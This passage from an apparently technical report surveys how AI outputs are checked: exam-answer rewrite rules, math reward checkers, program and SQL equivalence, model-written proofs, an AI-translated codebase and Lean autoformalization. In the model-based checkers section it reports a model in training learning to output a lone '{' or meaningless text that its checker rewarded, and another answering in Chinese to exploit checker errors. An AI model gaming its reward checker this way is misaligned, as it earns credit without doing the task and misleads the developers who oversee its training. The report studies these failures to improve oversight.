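Baumgartner and McGinness state that all their rules are sound, but the rules rewrite x·x⁻¹ to x⁰ and then to 1 without requiring x to be nonzero. The condition is needed because 0⁻¹ has no value.

This can make the rules contradict each other. For example, adding the exponents first in (a − a)¹·(a − a)⁻¹ gives 1, but simplifying a − a first gives 0·0⁻¹, which the rule 0·x → 0 turns into 0. A program that only simplifies exam answers may never be given such an expression, but completion would derive 1 = 0 from the mismatch. The researchers plan to examine critical pairs and add rules that improve confluence, so they would need to restrict cancellation first.

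Another rule multiplies nested exponents, so it turns (x²)^½ into x. This is the unsound square-root rule from the section on writing rules. It is harmless for speeds and masses but not for velocities, which can be negative.

The researchers also built a version that compares equations with Z3 instead of rewrite rules. It assumes that no denominator is zero and checks whether the student's equation and the answer key always agree under that assumption. It is reasonable to assume that a mass is not zero, but an answer that divides by a velocity may not cover an object at rest.

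### The test on exam answers

The researchers tested both versions on two questions from the 2023 Australian Physics Olympiad exam, each with 1,526 responses, some of them blank. The first question asked for an equation for the conservation of energy when a moving ball hits one at rest. The short answer is E₀ = E₁ + E₂, but many students wrote out the kinetic energies, so the system replaced each energy with its formula, such as m₁v₀²/2. Because students can also rearrange an equation in many ways, the rule-based version had SymPy solve every equation for the initial speed v₀, then compared the results. The second question asked for two equations for the conservation of momentum that included the balls' scattering angles, and each equation was worth half a mark.

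In the table, a failure is a response that received no mark or a different mark from the correct one.

| Method | Failures, energy | Time, energy | Failures, momentum | Time, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite rules | 0 | 1,140 s | 1 | 612 s |
| Rewrite rules with four added facts | 0 | 1,210 s | 0 | 870 s |
| Z3 with all trigonometric axioms | 18 | 550 s | 355 | 5,000 s |
| Z3 with fewer axioms | 0 | 16 s | 5 | 40 s |

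With all seven trigonometric axioms, Z3 timed out on answers containing sines or cosines. It also failed on square roots. The researchers removed most of the axioms and replaced each square root √u with a new variable r, adding the conditions r ≥ 0 and r² = u. Z3 was then far faster than the rewrite rules, which run in unoptimized Python. But with so few axioms, it treats sine and cosine as almost arbitrary functions, so it can report that two equivalent answers differ. It gave no credit for a correct equation that used sin(π/2 − φ) in place of cos φ. In its other four failures it returned "unknown", which at least alerts the marker.

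The rewrite rules failed on the same equation. They expanded sin(π/2 − φ) into sin(π/2)·cos φ − cos(π/2)·sin φ but had no values for sin(π/2) and cos(π/2). The comparison was therefore inconclusive, and because the marking formula gives credit only for a match, a correct answer got none.

Adding four facts about sine and cosine fixed this. The researchers chose these facts after seeing the response that needed them, and chose Z3's smaller set of axioms after seeing Z3's failures, so both methods would probably do worse on a new exam. The paper gives one of the four facts as cos(π) → 1, but cos(π) is −1. If the program contains the same mistake, no response in the test exposed it.

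A larger problem is that the test used correctly transcribed equations. In practice the language model has to transcribe them, and Phi 4, a model with 14 billion parameters, did so with only 73% accuracy, even with Z3 checking the syntax of each equation and returning faulty ones for repair. A syntax check cannot detect a well-formed equation that the student never wrote. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Can Large Language Models Correctly Interpret Equations with Errors?* (2025), found that models tended to invent equations when a student referred to a nonexistent attachment.

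Such inventions can lead AlphaPhysics to accept wrong answers, because it gives credit if any equation in the response matches the key. Current models would probably transcribe more accurately, but the rewrite rules cannot detect the remaining errors. Students and teachers can check and correct the transcription, though students have little reason to report an error that earned them a mark.

### How reward checkers compare answers

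When developers train a model on mathematics, the model typically writes several answers to each problem, and a checker rewards those that match the key. A rule-based checker usually works in four steps:

1. Extract the final answer from the response, for example from a box around it.
2. Clean up the text by removing spaces, typesetting commands and sometimes units.
3. Parse the text into an expression, if possible.
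4. Compare it with the key as a string, as a number within some tolerance, or with a computer algebra system.

The first step alone can cause many false acceptances. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes testing a checker with 120 wrong answers designed to probe it. The loosest version, which relied on the first number in the response, accepted 100. Requiring an explicit marker for the final answer reduced this to 28, and a stricter reading of the number reduced it to none.

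In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured errors in the other steps by rewriting 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a line break. Rejecting such an answer is always an error, so nobody has to judge the cases by hand. Four checker configurations produced 307,420 verdicts, including some on answers that Xin had deliberately made wrong. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers they were supposed to handle.

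Two of the configurations were different settings of Math-Verify, a library from Hugging Face, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs. With the default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the false rejections. For instance, this setting accepted ½ but rejected ½ followed by a full stop. Developers could fix most of these errors without any new mathematics. However, the percentages depend on Xin's choice of rewrites, and models may produce the troublesome forms more or less often than those rewrites do.

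Another configuration compares strings first, then numbers, then symbolic expressions. It returned no verdict on 12.7% of equivalent answers and accepted the rest. Its numerical test had a serious fault because it allowed a relative difference of one part in 10,000. The test rejected every answer that was off by one when the key was below 10,000, but accepted all such answers when the key was 10,000 or more, so 10,001 passed for 10,000. Comparing whole numbers exactly would prevent this.

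Numerical comparison can still be useful if the checker acts only on the right results. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a checker that looks for false equations while a model is reasoning. It puts sampled values into both sides of an equation and returns "holds", "fails", "not evaluable" or "timeout". It interrupts the model only when the result is "fails", and it can supply the values at which the two sides disagree. Unlike the random test for polynomials in the previous section, this check uses approximate arithmetic on many kinds of formula, so "holds" has no general bound on the chance of error.

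### Which correct answers fail

Huang and colleagues found that the share of correct answers a checker rejects varies greatly with the checker and the problems. The table shows this share for three checkers, using answers from a 32-billion-parameter model that reasons at length.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
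| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Hugging Face | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

The verl checker mainly compares strings, while the other two can parse typeset formulas. All three performed poorly on the science questions, whose answers take more varied forms, but at least 98% of the answers they accepted there were correct.

In one example, the answer key used the binomial coefficient symbol for the number of ways to choose four items from n, while the model's answer was n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. A checker needs the symbol's definition to match them. In another, the key was π/4 and the model's answer was 45°. A checker that strips the degree sign has to compare π/4 with 45, and it can determine that 45 is in degrees only from the question.

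Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of one checker's rejections were wrong, and they sorted the errors by cause. The most common cause was ordinary language in either the answer or the key. Formatting came next, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other. More rewrite rules could handle the differences in notation, but they would not help with answers that the checker cannot turn into expressions.

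Huang and colleagues found that the Hugging Face checker rejected about 8% of correct answers from models that reason at length, a higher share than for weaker models. The stronger models solved harder problems, whose answers were more difficult to check.

### What false rejections do to training

The training method in these studies compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same problem. If all of them receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem. This can happen if the checker wrongly rejects the only correct answer in the group.

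Xu and colleagues measured how often a rule-based checker rejects correct answers, using eight answers per problem. Early in training, the checker found no correct answer for about half of the problems. When language models rechecked the answers, they found no correct answer for only 35%. By the end of training, the checker had rejected at least one correct answer for about half of the problems.

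Models can also learn to adapt their answers to a checker's errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of checker errors, mentions a model that learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers in English.

To recover the lost answers, Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that rechecks any answer the rules reject. They trained it on 159,000 examples, half with correct answers and half with incorrect ones. Training a model with TinyV took only 6% longer. It raised one 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of problems with hard-to-check answers from 58.6% to 68.7%. The model's average over four tests rose less, from 51.8% to 54.5%.

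The training problems came from those where the rules had already rejected correct answers, so the benefit would probably be smaller on a typical collection. TinyV checks only the answers that the rules reject, so it can't correct the rules when they accept a wrong answer. It can also accept wrong answers that the rules had rejected, and Gupta and Joshi point out that the researchers did not report how often this happens.

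### Model-based checkers

A language model can recognize that 45° equals π/4 without a special rule, but it can also accept a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

A reward model gives each answer a score, and the developer chooses the passing mark. A higher mark rejects more wrong answers but also more correct ones. *Hybrid Reinforcement* tested a reward model with 7 billion parameters on 750 answers to problems that are difficult to check. With a passing mark of 1, the model accepted 91.7% of the correct answers and 46.4% of the wrong ones. Raising the mark to 7 reduced these figures to 62.4% and 18.1%. The best rule-based checker accepted 68.4% of the correct answers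 and none of the wrong ones, so on these problems it did better on both measures than the reward model with a passing mark of 7.

Combining rules with a model can work better than using either alone. In one test on the Skywork-OR1 problems, Huang and colleagues took the answers that the Hugging Face rules rejected and gave them to a model trained to check answers. The share of correct answers rejected fell from 12.3% to 2.4%, while the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose only from 1.2% to 2.0%.

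These figures come from a fixed set of answers, whereas a model in training can learn to produce wrong answers that its checker accepts. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several combined checkers. Using an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter language model as the second checker raised the average test score from 55.0 to 57.3 but lengthened training time by 25.7%. They then fine-tuned this second checker to judge answers more accurately, and it did better on the fixed set. But after about 450 training steps with it, rewards rose sharply while the quality of the answers, as judged by GPT-4o, fell. The model had learned to output a single "{" or a long stretch of meaningless text, which the checker accepted.

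A checker that gave its verdict without first writing out any reasoning resisted this much better. The rewards it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. The researchers suggest that misleading text in an answer can steer a checker's written reasoning, which gives the model being trained more to exploit.

### Scores within limits

*Hybrid Reinforcement* presents HERO, a method that uses a reward model to rank answers separately within the group that a rule-based checker accepts and the group it rejects. Rejected answers score between −α and α, and accepted answers score between 1 − β and 1 + β. If α and β are both 0.05, every rejected answer scores at most 0.05 and every accepted one at least 0.95, so the reward model cannot score a rejected answer above an accepted one. HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

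A 4-billion-parameter model trained with HERO on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers scored 66.3 on problems whose answers are hard to check, compared with 57.1 when trained with rules alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. When the training problems were also hard to check, HERO's lead was smaller, with scores of 56.5, 54.2 and 53.7 respectively. GPT-4o graded these tests, so the scores include any errors it made.

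Under HERO, a correct answer that the rules wrongly reject still ranks below every answer they accept. HERO helps most when the rules accept all the answers to a problem or reject them all, because the reward model can still rank those answers. If the rules reject them all, the reward model alone determines which answers the training favours, and the rules do not correct its mistakes.

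## Checking generated programs

A checker for mathematical answers mostly compares values, but a program can also write files, stop with an error, round its results or run for an hour. Before comparing two programs, one has to decide which of these behaviors the new program must preserve.

### What must stay the same

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EquiBench*, needed four definitions of equivalence for one collection of program pairs:

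| Programs | Equivalent if, on the same input, |
|---|---|
| C programs with unused code removed | their variables hold the same values at all corresponding points |
| CUDA programs, which run on graphics chips | their results agree apart from rounding |
| x86-64 machine code | chosen output registers (storage slots in the processor) hold the same values |
| Python solutions to contest problems | they print the same output, for every input the problem allows |

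These definitions can give different results for the same change. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A program that adds numbers in a new order is therefore equivalent to the original under the CUDA definition, but not under a definition that requires every digit to match.

Sometimes equivalence also depends on running time. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, built a set of human-written contest programs and counted two as different if one passed all the contest's tests and the other failed any. Contest judges also fail programs that exceed the time limit, so a correct but slow program can count as different from an equally correct but faster one. Running time can also affect security. If a password check stops at the first wrong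 letter, an attacker can time it to work out how many letters were right.

### Refinement

The new program has to match the old one only on inputs for which the old one's behaviour is defined. In C, adding 1 to the largest int is undefined, so the compiled program may do anything. A compiler may therefore replace the test x + 1 > x with "true", because the test is true for every smaller x and any result is acceptable for the largest. Replacing "true" with x + 1 > x is wrong, because it would introduce undefined behaviour into a program that had none.

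A new program refines an old one if, on every input, it does only what the old one was allowed to do. Two programs are equivalent if each refines the other. Comparing normal forms can't distinguish refinement from equivalence because the comparison is symmetric. A checker without a rule that rewrites x + 1 > x to "true" rejects that valid change, but adding the rule makes it also accept the invalid reverse change.

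An overseer can instead use an SMT solver to search for an input on which the new program does something the old one doesn't allow. Alive2, a tool that checks optimizations in the LLVM compiler, works this way. It covers loops only up to a fixed number of iterations, as Wang and colleagues note.

### Code without loops

If a program has no loops and works on numbers of a fixed size, each bit of its output is a formula in the bits of its input. An ordered decision diagram provides a normal form for such formulas. It is a flowchart that asks about the variables one at a time, in a fixed order, and ends at "true" or "false". Two rules shrink it:

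- Remove a question if both answers lead to the same place.
- Merge two questions about the same variable if "yes" leads to the same place from both, and so does "no".

Each step removes a question, so the process must end. Randal Bryant proved in 1986 that the final diagram depends only on the function and the order of the variables. For example, "(a and b) or (a and c)" and "a and (b or c)" both lead to this diagram when the order is a, b, c:

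1. Ask about a. If it is false, the result is false.
2. Ask about b. If it is true, the result is true.
3. Ask about c. The result is the value of c.

The order can greatly affect the size of the diagram. For the formula "(a₁ and b₁) or (a₂ and b₂) or … or (a₂₀ and b₂₀)", the diagram has 40 questions if b₁ comes straight after a₁, b₂ after a₂ and so on. If all the a's come first, it has 2,097,150, because it needs a separate branch for every combination of their values. Bryant proved in 1991 that diagrams for the middle bit of a product grow exponentially with the length of the two numbers being multiplied, whatever the order.

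One of EquiBench's machine-code pairs is much easier to check. Both programs count the 1s in a 64-bit number, one by looping through the bits and the other with a single processor instruction. The loop needs at most 64 passes, so a checker can write them all out. After any number of bits, only the count so far matters, so the diagrams stay small, with at most 64 questions about each bit.

### Patterns in text

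For regular expressions, the smallest state machine serves as the normal form. Suppose user names must match [a-z]+([0-9]|[a-z])\*, meaning one or more lowercase letters followed by any mix of digits and lowercase letters. A model simplifies this to [a-z][a-z0-9]\*. Both expressions lead to the same machine with three states, for "nothing read yet", "valid so far" and "invalid". If the model had written [a-z0-9]+ instead, the machines would differ, because that expression accepts the string "7" and the original does not.

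A finite set of tests would also be enough. If two machines with m and n states accept different strings, they disagree on some string with fewer than m + n characters.

The verdict covers only which strings the patterns match. In most programming languages, brackets in a pattern also save the text they match. The simplified pattern has no brackets, so a program that reads the saved text would stop working. Many languages also let a pattern refer back to saved text, which makes equivalence undecidable.

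### Database queries

SQL is the standard language for asking questions of a database. The simplest queries combine rows from several tables, keep those that meet some equations, and return certain columns. If such a query removes duplicate rows, it has a minimal form. For example:

```
SELECT DISTINCT a.city
FROM customers a, customers b
WHERE a.city = b.city
```

The second mention of the table, b, adds nothing, because b can be the same row as a. Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin showed in 1977 that deleting unnecessary mentions leads to a single smallest query, apart from the names of variables. Deciding whether a mention is unnecessary is NP-complete, but most queries are short. In real SQL, a missing value doesn't count as equal to itself, so the simplification is correct only if every customer has a city.

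Without DISTINCT, the two queries are not equivalent. A city with three customers would appear nine times in the longer query's result and three times in the shorter one's.

Larger parts of SQL have no such normal form. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) points out that equivalence is undecidable for relational algebra, the core of SQL, where queries can also subtract one result from another. If two queries differ, a search through all finite databases will eventually find one where their results differ, but no algorithm can confirm every equivalence.

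### Queries as sums of products

One line of work translates each query into an algebraic expression for the number of times it returns each possible row t. *Proving Cypher Query Equivalence* (2025) describes how. A table R becomes a function R(t) that counts the copies of t in the table, and a condition becomes 1 if true and 0 if false. Joining tables multiplies these numbers, and appending one result to another adds them. Dropping a column sums over all the values it could have.

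Many query optimizations then follow from school algebra. Suppose a query puts tables R and S together and keeps the rows that meet condition b. Filtering each table first gives the same result, because

(R(t) + S(t)) × b(t) = R(t) × b(t) + S(t) × b(t)

*HoTTSQL* (2016) proves this optimization by the same law. The UDP tool goes further by rewriting both queries into a standard form and checking whether the forms match apart from variable names. *A Symbolic Approach to Proving Query Equivalence Under Bag Semantics* (2020) normalizes the queries themselves into unions of simpler ones.

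The sums are hard for SMT solvers to handle because they range over every possible row. *Bound to be Complete* (2026) eliminates the sums by finding which rows can contribute a nonzero term. For instance, the expression [r = t] + [r is missing] is zero unless r equals t or is missing, so a sum over all r has at most two nonzero terms.

Here is a pair of queries to compare, adapted from *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026). Each customer has a unique id.

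```
A:  SELECT DISTINCT name FROM customers WHERE vip = 1

B:  SELECT name FROM
      (SELECT DISTINCT id, name FROM customers WHERE vip = 1)
```

Suppose k important customers are called Ana. In the sum for the name Ana, each of them contributes 1, which makes k. Query A removes duplicate names, so it turns any positive total into 1. Query B removes duplicates only among pairs of id and name, and there are none, so the total remains k. The results are the same when k is 1 and differ when k is 2:

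| id | name | vip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 1 |
| 2 | Ana | 1 |

Query A returns Ana once and query B returns her twice. No database with a single row can separate them.

*Few Rows Tell Them Apart* proves that if two simple queries like these differ, they differ on some database with at most 2ʷ × q rows. Here q is the number of times a query mentions a table, and w is the number of columns it reads whose values can create duplicates. For this pair, q and w are both 1 (the column is id), so databases with at most two rows are enough to tell whether the queries differ.

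The proof resembles the random test for polynomials. It uses databases where each source of duplicates has an adjustable number of values, such as k above. The number of times a query returns a given row is then a polynomial in these numbers. If the queries differ, the difference between their polynomials contains a top-degree term in which each variable appears exactly once. A theorem of Noga Alon then shows that trying only the values 1 and 2 for each variable is enough to find a difference. For these queries, a search up to the limit that finds no difference therefore proves equivalence.

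### Searching for a database that separates two queries

Developers usually test a generated query by running it on one fixed database and comparing the results with those of a reference query. *Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this can fail. A query that should return employees earning more than 50,000 but leaves out that condition still passes if everyone relevant in the test database earns more than that.

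*SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches for a better test of whether two queries are equivalent. SpotIt starts with one row per table and treats each entry as an unknown. An SMT solver looks for values that make the two queries return different rows. If there are none, SpotIt allows another row per table, up to five. If the solver finds such values, SpotIt runs both queries on the resulting database to confirm the difference.

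SpotIt checked ten systems that translate questions into SQL, using 1,533 questions from the BIRD benchmark. It checked only the queries that had passed BIRD's own test. Each separating database it found, meaning one on which a query and its reference return different results, was also tried on the other systems' queries. The systems' accuracy fell by 10.2 to 14.3 percentage points. The system with the highest official score dropped from 71.3% to 57.8% and from first place to fourth, because about 19% of its queries that had passed the official test differed from the reference. SpotIt took less than four seconds on average to find a separating database.

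These figures probably understate how many different queries the official test accepts, because a query keeps its credit if SpotIt runs out of time or can't handle it. Even when SpotIt finds no difference between two queries, they could still differ on larger databases than it searched. SpotIt found few additional differences beyond three rows per table, but *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* mentions two pairs of queries from another evaluation that need more than a thousand rows to tell apart. SpotIt also ignored duplicate rows because BIRD does, so queries A and B above count as equivalent.

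A generated query can differ from the reference and still be correct. The researchers examined 50 of the differences by hand. The reference was wrong in more than half of them, the generated query was wrong in 26%, and the question was ambiguous in 10%. On 36 questions, all ten systems' queries had passed the official test but differed from the reference. The reference was wrong in 31 of these cases, and the systems were wrong in only two. An overseer who treated every mismatch as an error would penalize many correct queries.

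One ambiguous question asked how many male patients had been tested and met certain other conditions. The reference query counted a patient once for each examination, while the generated query counted each patient once. Both returned 2 on the official database. A hospital needs the first count to measure its workload and the second to know how many people it saw.

Zeng and colleagues argue that business software often needs only "weak" equivalence, meaning that two queries will most likely give the same results on the data actually in use. This standard avoids rejecting a useful query over a column's name, but it would also accept the query without the salary condition as long as everyone earns more than 50,000. An overseer who approves a query for repeated use needs a stricter standard, since the data will change. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* cites an industrial study in which language models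 rewrote more than 3,100 production queries and about a third of the rewrites returned different results.

### Loops, memory and the outside world

A loop can run any number of times, so a proof of equivalence needs an invariant, which is a statement that remains true after every pass. For two programs, it describes how their variables correspond. For example, one program starts with x = 0, adds 1 to x in each of n passes and returns 2x. Another starts with y = 0, adds 2 to y in each of n passes and returns y. The invariant is y = 2x:

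1. It holds at the start, because 0 = 2 × 0.
2. If it holds before a pass, it holds afterwards, because y + 2 = 2(x + 1).
3. Both loops make n passes, and at the end y = 2x means that the results are equal.

This covers every n, not just those up to a limit. Given the invariant, a program can often check these steps. Because equivalence is undecidable, no program can find a suitable invariant for every equivalent pair, but a language model can suggest one.

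Invariants for real code are more complicated. In the Mandelbrot example from the start of the report, the original program resets x and y after finishing a pixel, while the optimized version resets them only when the next pixel begins. The invariant that Wang and colleagues describe therefore has three cases. Before the first pixel, x and y are zero in both programs. Between pixels, they are guaranteed to have been reset only in the original. After the last pixel, they have the same values in both programs.

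Memory adds another difficulty, because two names can refer to the same place. Suppose a program stores 1 at address p, then stores 2 at address q, and returns the value at p. Replacing the whole calculation with "return 1" is correct only if p and q are different addresses, because otherwise the original returns 2. The checker therefore has to prove that p and q are never the same.

To check whether two programs that communicate are equivalent, we have to compare their whole sequences of visible actions. If one program deletes a file before copying it and the other copies it first, both may finish with the same message but leave different files behind. The reply to one action can also affect the next, so the programs have to agree for every possible reply.

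When several threads of a program run at once, the result may depend on which thread is faster. Li and colleagues took an optimized CUDA program with two instructions that make faster threads wait for slower ones, then removed one instruction at a time. Both changes allow threads to read the wrong data. Ordinary tests can miss such errors if the timing happens to be harmless. OpenAI's o3-mini had correctly judged the original pair of programs, but it accepted both faulty versions as equivalent.

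### How well models judge equivalence

EquiBench contains 2,400 pairs of programs, with 200 equivalent and 200 inequivalent pairs in each of six categories. Li and colleagues tested 17 models from early 2025 or earlier. Of these, o3-mini had the highest overall accuracy at 78.0%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

| Category | o3-mini | Best of 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| C, unused code removed | 68.8% | 68.8% |
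| CUDA, different schedules | 59.0% | 62.3% |
| x86-64, optimized machine code | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Python, different algorithms | 84.2% | 84.2% |
| Python, renamed variables | 88.2% | 91.5% |
| Python, both changes | 83.2% | 83.2% |

On CUDA programs, o3-mini was strongly biased toward judging pairs inequivalent, which the averages don't show. It recognized 90.5% of the inequivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. Optimization makes programs look very different, and this apparently led the model to judge that they behave differently. The 90.5% probably overstates how well the model detects inequivalence, because the researchers made these inequivalent pairs by combining code from unrelated programs. The missing wait instructions are closer to the errors that an overseer has to find in practice.

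Sun and colleagues later tested o4-mini, which is newer than o3-mini but also dated, on two of the Python categories. It scored 91% on renamed variables and 82% on different algorithms, close to o3-mini's results. On the researchers' own pairs of programs in the same language, o4-mini correctly classified 80–84% of the equivalent pairs and 83–93% of the inequivalent ones. Its answers varied considerably between runs with identical settings. A small Mistral model labeled almost every pair equivalent and correctly classified only 2–3% of the inequivalent ones.

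In both studies, two contest programs count as equivalent if both passed the contest's tests. A wrong program can pass by luck, so a model that detects the program's error and judges the pair not equivalent would be marked wrong.

*Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that training a model on equivalence problems with formally verified answers improved its scores in several EquiBench categories. But an overseer can't tell from a better score which of the model's verdicts to trust.

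### Asking for a proof

For this reason, Wang and colleagues, in the November 2026 study that opened this report, asked models for proofs. A model splits both programs into corresponding parts and specifies how the variables are related before and after each pair of parts. A checking program verifies that these claims fit together, and cvc5, an SMT solver, checks the logical steps. The model can mark a claim it can't prove as an assumption and leave it to cvc5.

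The researchers wrote two small programming languages for the test, so that models couldn't rely on familiar code. Both use unusual symbols, such as a triangle for multiplication. In one, a loop continues while its condition is false instead of true.

With feedback, the model can first try to prove its assumptions. The checker then reports any faults, and the model can revise the proof up to twice. The table shows results for 200 tasks per model. The last column gives the share of the program text that the model left to cvc5 in proofs accepted without feedback.

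| Model | Correct verdict | Proof accepted, no feedback | Proof accepted, with feedback | Left to cvc5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100% | 94.0% | over 97% | 16.3% |
| Opus-5.5 | 91.0% | 54.5% | 97.5% | 29.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 53.0% | 79.5% | 77.4% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% | 73.5% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.0% | 40.0% | about 50% | 94.1% |

Many of the first failures had little to do with understanding programs. Opus's proofs broke the required format in 58 tasks but contained a false assumption in only seven, which helps explain its large improvement. GPT-6-Luna more often made claims that were individually true but did not fit together.

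All 200 pairs are equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would score 100% in the second column. The proofs are more informative because a model can't produce an acceptable one by guessing the verdict. But when a model leaves a loop to cvc5, the solver checks only a fixed number of passes. GPT-6.1-Sol gave an invariant for at least one loop in 77% of its accepted first proofs. GPT-6-Luna and Qwen did so in about 17% and otherwise left every loop to the solver, so most of their accepted proofs establish equivalence only up to the fixed number of passes.

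The researchers also asked the models to judge individual claims from their own proofs. The models agreed with cvc5 on 98.8% of the claims, but most of them were true. Of the 411 claims that cvc5 had refuted, the models accepted 27, or 6.6%. An overseer who let a model check its own proof would therefore miss some errors that the solver finds.

### The Bun port

Nobody has yet proved a program of several hundred thousand lines equivalent to its AI-written translation, but people already use such translations. Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, who works at Anthropic, had Claude translate about 535,000 lines from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in the Zig version.

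The plan was to translate each of the 1,448 files as literally as possible. One copy of Claude wrote the Rust code, and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong. These reviewers couldn't see the writer's reasoning. They found, for example, code that compiled without errors but would release the same memory twice.

The main evidence that the two versions behave the same came from Bun's existing tests. They are written in TypeScript, so they run unchanged on either version. On Linux they make almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code once all the tests passed on six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

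By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked before the translation and no longer did. The team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Four examples:

| Zig version | Rust version | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Assert" runs the code inside it in every build | "Debug_assert" drops that code from release builds | Live updating broke in some web projects, but only in release builds |
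| Ignored an odd byte at the end of certain text | Stopped with an error | Reading such text crashed the program |
| Stored extra file names in blocks of 2,048 | Used a temporary block size of 64 that nobody had replaced | The limit fell from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and real projects reached it |
| Replaced colour codes before inserting a package's name | Replaced them afterwards | The name "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" |

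The third case also exposed an old mistake: both versions tried to use a position just past the end of a list. On Mac and Linux, the Zig version didn't check for this and would have overwritten other memory. The Rust version stopped with an error, which is a valid refinement if we treat the overwriting as undefined behaviour. The lower limit isn't a valid refinement, because the Zig version handled the 270,273rd name correctly.

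The new version was never meant to match the old one in every respect. It fixes 128 bugs in the old version, and in one test it used 609 MB of memory where the old version used 6,745 MB. One of Bun's tests, which required an error on a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, failed because the new version needed less working memory and could read the file.

Passing the tests is strong evidence for the behaviour they cover, but at least 19 faults got past both the tests and the reviewers. The reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code, so they may have made the same mistakes. Since the merge, the team has run Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, about 100 billion times on automatically generated inputs, which has led to around 15 proposed fixes. Running the old version on the same inputs and comparing the results would reveal differences as well as crashes, though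 someone would have to separate the accidental differences from the intended ones.

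## Checking formal statements and proofs

When an AI system proves a theorem in Lean, Lean's core program checks the reasoning, so people don't have to. But it checks the proof against a formal statement of the theorem, which an AI system often writes too. Lean can't check whether that statement means what people intended.

### The statement is the weak point

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set, such as the interval from 0 to 1, attains its maximum. In ordinary notation, they make these claims about a continuous function f on a compact set K:

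| Claim | Problem |
|---|---|
| If K is not empty, some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | None |
| Some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | False if K is empty |
| If K is not empty, then for every y in K, some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) | True of every function, because x can be y |

Lean accepts all three as well-formed. The second is false, so failed attempts to prove it may expose the error. The third is more dangerous because it has nothing to do with maxima, yet a prover can prove it in one line.

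Such errors are common. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reports that 87.2% of one AI agent's translations into Lean compiled, but only 57.7% passed a faithfulness test. People make them too. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined published Lean 4 versions of ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate exercises, and found mistakes in 118 of the formal statements.

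An error in a definition can spread to everything built on it. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, used AI agents to turn a logic textbook into 85,000 lines of Lean. One of the book's rules allows a step from A(y) to "A holds for everything", provided that y does not appear in the assumptions. An agent left out this condition, which comes at the end of a long definition, and Lean accepted the faulty rule. An agent later failed repeatedly to prove a theorem that depended on the rule, and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. Human experts had to find and fix such errors, and spent about six person-months on the whole project.

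When an overseer has a trusted formal statement (the reference) to compare with the AI system's version (the candidate), the overseer has to decide which differences matter. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) treats the equivalence criterion as a choice that each project has to make, and notes that it is hard to specify.

### Too strict and too loose

Lean's built-in equality, which unfolds definitions and computes, accepts 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 = 2 as the same statement, but not x + y = z and y + x = z. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* that n + 0 equals n by computation, but 0 + n does not. Lean defines addition by the rules n + 0 → n and n + s(m) → s(n + m), and neither applies to 0 + n while n is a variable.

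This equality is too strict to grade translations. In the tests reported in *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025), it accepted about 36% of the correct translations for competition problems and 6% for ProofNet exercises.

Another option is to ask a prover to derive each statement from the other. *ProofBridge* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025) uses this test to measure whether a translation is correct and to give feedback to the model that wrote it. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the test is too loose, using the example of 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem. Both now have Lean proofs, so a prover can derive either statement from the other by ignoring the assumption and using the existing proof.

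In terms of rewriting, the test adds a rule P → True for every theorem P that the prover can prove, so all of these theorems have the same normal form. With a stronger prover, the test adds more such rules and accepts more unrelated pairs as equivalent.

### Limiting the proofs

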